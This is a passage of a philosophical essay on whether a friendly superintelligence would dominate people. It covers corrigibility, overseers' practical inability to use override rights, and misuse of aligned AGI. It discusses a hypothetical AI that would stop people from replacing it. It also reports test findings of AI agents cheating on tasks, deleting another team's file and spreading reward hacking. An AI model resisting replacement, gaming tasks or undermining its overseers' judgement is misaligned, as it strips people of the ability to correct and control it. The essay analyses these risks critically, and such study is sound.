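Both treat the machine as an agent with a will of its own, which not everyone accepts. According to Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms have no wills or intentions and so cannot dominate anyone. On their view, an AI that blocks someone's plans is more like a landslide than a master. They accept that people can dominate others *through* an algorithm, for example if a bank uses one to decide on loans and customers cannot challenge its decisions. We will assume for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI could itself be a dominating agent, since otherwise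 Sparrow's question does not arise.

### Why kindness is not enough for Sparrow

A dog may be free to roam the house, but only as long as its owner lets it. Sparrow thinks people would be in the same position under a friendly superintelligence, however well it treated them.

One objection is that a friendly AI's power might not be arbitrary, because the AI would interfere with people only for their own good. Sparrow answers that a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator. He thinks such power is compatible with freedom only if people could resist it.

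An AI might instead ask people what they want and then carry out their decisions, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, which he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. But he says that power must be "hostage to reason". Whoever holds it must listen to arguments and give people reasons they accept, and something must be able to stop its use if they remain unconvinced. Citizens can stop a government, as a last resort, by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that people could not overthrow a superintelligent AI, which is why they want it to be friendly. If the people of a valley objected to a dam, the AI might listen and cancel the project, but only because it chose to.

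Sparrow adds that people would fail Pettit's eyeball test. They would have a strong incentive to please the AI, as cats and dogs please their owners to get food. This point depends on probability more than his others do. If the AI were almost certain never to turn against anyone and did not care whether people pleased it, people would gain as little by flattering it as Alan would by flattering Bertram.

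### An AI that could not want to harm people

Designers might try to guarantee that the AI would never want to act against people's interests. Sparrow says this possibility pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits, but he thinks the AI would still dominate people because it could harm them if it wanted to.

But he accepts that people could keep their freedom if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to. Such an AI would be roughly like Ned, who is incapable of deciding to plough up a tenant's crop, rather than Maud, who has firm principles.

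Sparrow doubts that this exception will be much use. A machine with such limits on its desires might not count as an agent, or as genuinely intelligent, and people probably could not impose the limits on a superintelligence. Fixing the machine's motives permanently would also be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips ends up using people as raw material.

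The exception also seems too generous by Sparrow's own standards. Ned cannot decide to interfere with his tenants' crops at all, but an AI that could not want to harm people might still interfere with them for their own good. If it closed every cigarette factory because smoking is bad for people, it would not be acting against their interests, but it would be behaving exactly like the benevolent dictator, and nobody could stop it.

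To resemble Ned, the AI would have to be unable to want to override people's judgment of their own interests. Since people disagree about what is good for them, its design would also need a fair way to settle these disagreements. Such an AI would be much harder to build than one that was only benevolent.

### Luck's parallel with God

Luck explains why it matters whether Sparrow is right about the best outcome. Most people will board a plane that might crash, because it will probably arrive safely. But nobody should board if the best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives after a few traumatic days. Similarly, if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for people, they can decide not to build one without working out how likely each outcome is, as long as the alternatives are not worse.

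In condensed form, Luck's version of Sparrow's argument is:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If people should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

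Luck then replaces the superintelligence in Sparrow's argument with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. If the argument works, people should not want this God to exist either. Anyone who wants such a God to exist, whether or not they believe in one, must either find a relevant difference between the two cases or reject one of the argument's premises.

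Luck considers each of Sparrow's reasons and finds that it applies to God as much as to a superintelligence. God's goodness gives people no control over what God does. God might consult them before sending a flood, but they could not remove God from power if they disagreed. They are not God's equals, just as they would not be a superintelligence's equals.

Sparrow doubts that a machine with fixed motives could be an agent, but this doesn't separate the cases either. A perfectly good being cannot have immoral desires, yet philosophers do not usually deny that God is an agent. Luck points out that an ordinary decent person also cannot want to torture a child for fun. This is a good reply to Sparrow, but it leaves open whether anyone could build a superintelligence with such limits.

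A republican could accept that God's existence would make people unfree. God and an AI may also differ in a way that Luck's deliberately minimal conception of God leaves out. Many believers think God has a right to rule people because God created them. An AI could not claim authority on that ground, since people would have created it.

Luck also quotes a passage in which Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he describes. Luck suggests that Pettit's intuitions may therefore conflict with Sparrow's. But Pettit was worrying that people might not be good enough to keep a system of checks working, not suggesting that a good enough ruler would make the checks unnecessary.

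### Two futures and optimal freedom

Having found no difference, Luck rejects the first premise, that people should want to be free, at least if that means as free as possible. He compares two futures in which people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves and become decadent despite its efforts. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligent AI or is close to having one. In one future, the AI cannot act against people's interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, it can, and it stops them.

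Luck thinks the future in which the AI stops them is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", or as free as they can be while a wise and good agent can still interfere when that is right. Such an agent would not prevent every wrong. For example, it should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly, because the parent's freedom matters too. Luck cites Gheaus's argument that children are better off with parents who have some dominating power over them. He does not argue that adults need a guardian as children do.

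Republicans can agree with Luck about which future is better and still accept the premise. The aliens' freedom counts too, and people with an obedient superintelligence would have unchecked power over them. So Luck's story is a reason to limit people's power over the aliens, which a republican would want anyway. It does not follow that whatever limits people's power should itself be unchecked.

Luck could answer that only the AI in his story is strong enough to stop the attack. That is true, but the story also assumes that the AI is right. If an AI wrongly believed that people were about to commit an atrocity, it would interfere in the same way, and they would be just as unable to resist. To decide whether to build an AI that can overrule people, we would need to know how likely it is to be mistaken, as well as how good the results are when it is right.

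Luck grants Sparrow that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them less free, even if it never interfered. He denies only that this would be bad overall, so his argument does not support the claim that domination reduces to the probability of interference. Carter and Kramer would deny that people lost much freedom, as Kramer does in the case of the giant.

### What the AI would do if people tried to replace it

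Sparrow suspects that writers on AI overlook domination partly because they accept negative liberty, which he says requires only that nobody prevents us from doing what we want. That is the view Berlin abandoned, not Carter and Kramer's. Neither Sparrow nor Luck applies Carter and Kramer's account to AI, but we can work out what it implies.

On that account, it matters what the AI would do if people tried to replace it, even if they never try. An AI might leave them alone for centuries only because they never challenged its position. Its benevolence could even give it a reason to resist, because an AI that cared about people might stop them from replacing it if it believed its successor would serve them worse.

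Suppose one AI protects its position and another gives way when people challenge it.

| What people try to do | Chance that the protective AI stops them | Chance that the yielding AI stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Live as the AI recommends | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Ignore its recommendations | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Build a rival AI | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Replace it | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| **Average chance of going unhindered** | **0.525** | **0.999** |

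If people always live as the AI recommends, both AIs interfere equally rarely, so a record of their behaviour would not distinguish them. But if the four courses of action count equally, people under the protective AI have a freedom score of only 0.525. Carter and Kramer can therefore agree with Sparrow that the protective AI's kindness does not make people free. In their account, Sparrow's ultimate check, the ability to overthrow whoever governs, is one of the things people might try to do.

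Liberals would disagree with Sparrow about the yielding AI. People who live under it score 0.999, so on the liberal account they are almost completely free. Sparrow could still say that they could replace the AI only because it let them, just as republicans say that Dora travels only because the new overseer lets her.

### How small risks add up

The yielding AI's score covers a single period, but a small yearly risk that its disposition will change becomes large over time. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a change is about 9.5 per cent over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and about 63 per cent over a thousand years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Keeping that chance below 1 per cent over a thousand years would require a yearly risk of no more than about one in 100,000.

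Carter's measure accounts for these later risks. A change might also have permanent consequences. If a slave's master turns cruel, other people might rescue the slave or change the law, but by assumption nobody could overpower a hostile superintelligence.

The calculation assumes that each year brings a new, independent risk, such as a faulty update. But suppose the AI's disposition can never change, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that its designers made a mistake at the start. The risk then stays at 0.1 per cent however long the AI lasts. So people would need to know where the risk came from as well as how large it was.

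Current AI systems are very far from near-certain benevolence. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8 per cent of runs, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Even an agent that cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. But these rates do not measure benevolence. In one of the test's examples, an agent freed up storage space by deleting a file that another team was using, which need not involve any ill will. An agent that never cheats may also not care about people. The rates depend on circumstances too.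 Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. Asking the models about their behaviour is not a reliable alternative, since AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that they described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. Rates of cheating on ordinary tasks also do not show what an AI would do if people tried to replace it and it could stop them.

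### Who could change the AI's disposition

An AI's designers may be able to rewrite its goals, whereas other people cannot easily rewrite Maud's character. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, discuss this danger for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. They think an AGI whose goals differed from its designers' might take control of humanity. They argue that an *aligned* AGI, one that tries to do what its designers or users want, would also be dangerous, because it could give those people enough power to dominate everybody else.

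In principle, designers could avoid this by aligning the AGI with the goals of everyone whose interests matter morally. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this protection could easily fail in practice, because designers could later use the same techniques to give the AGI different goals. With current models, a small amount of further training can undo earlier safety training. A government could force well-meaning designers to make such changes, and anyone who stole the model could make them too.

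Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish two forms of alignment. An AGI is statically aligned with a group if its goals match the group's goals now. It is dynamically aligned if its goals will continue to match the group's goals as those change. Dynamic alignment makes the AGI less likely to turn against the group that controls it, but it also lets that group use the AGI for more elaborate and harmful plans. AI safety researchers often want systems to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct them from outside, but this also allows people to give them a harmful purpose.

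On Pettit's account, people who can redirect such an AGI whenever they like already dominate everyone else, even if they never intend to misuse it. They are like a master whose overseer obeys every order, so that the overseer's own kindness is little protection. Liberals would instead ask how likely the controllers are to misuse the AGI, and add that risk to the risk from the AGI itself. If each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the AGI turns against people on its own and a 1 per cent chance that its controllers turn it against them, the chance that neither happens in a century is (0.999 × 0.99)¹⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent.

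Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that an AGI with a stable goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed in most cases, because it would be so much more capable than the people trying to misuse it, though they add that training might not fully instil this goal. A republican would also object that if nobody could redirect the AGI, people would be safe from bad controllers but would depend on the AGI's own will. If someone could redirect it, they would depend on that person's will instead. A republican would therefore want everyone subject to the AGI to share control over it.

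### Overrides that people cannot use

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines an arrangement that seems to offer shared control. A superintelligence has a limited public task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions may suspend, replace or dissolve it, and they must renew its authority at regular intervals. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so any remaining problems do not come from ill will.

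Rost argues that the right to override the AI is not enough if people cannot use it in practice. Legislators often know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and change the bank's mandate. The people overseeing a superintelligence might be unable to follow its reasoning or work out what would have happened without it. It could also influence the measures they used to judge its performance. Normally, overseers who cannot follow an institution's reasoning can still question its leaders or replace them. Rost thinks these checks would fail together under a superintelligence, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work.

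The AI would also have to accept being overridden. Rost describes a corrigible superintelligence as one that accepts constraints it could overcome, and considers why it might do so. It might value accepting them, or conclude that keeping people's trust helped it to govern well. Otherwise, its architecture would have to make escape impossible, and nobody has shown how to do that for a superintelligence. Unless someone finds a way, people will be able to override the AI only while it is willing to let them. Republicans would compare their position to that of a slave whose benevolent master promises to let him go whenever he asks.

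Republicans normally respond to domination by reforming institutions, for example by narrowing an official's powers or making the official easier to dismiss. Rost thinks it is unclear what to reform when the domination comes from the difference in ability between an AI and people. Pettit's theory assumes that rulers and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds, and Rost concludes that it would need new theoretical work to cover a superintelligence.

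One might object that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail standards drawn from democratic and republican theory. Rost answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely meet the standard of accountability, while the use of a secret algorithm in criminal sentencing partly fails the standard of legitimacy. This shows that not every powerful institution fails the standards, but it gives a liberal who rejects the republican standard no new reason to accept it.

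But the liberal account may miss part of the problem that Rost describes. Suppose the AI would let people switch it off at any time, but they cannot tell when they ought to. Nobody stops them, so Carter and Kramer would call them free to switch it off, just as a woman who wrongly believes that her door is locked is free to leave. A liberal has to say that these people lack knowledge, not freedom. Republicans can say that people do not really control a power if they cannot judge how its holder is using it.

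Rost suggests using several AIs that check one another, and giving them only tasks whose results people can judge. Using several AIs would help little if they could easily agree to act together, since they might then be what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team. Limiting their tasks seems more promising on both accounts. If people can judge the results, they can make better use of their right to override the AIs, and they are more likely to notice a change in an AI's behaviour before it does much harm.
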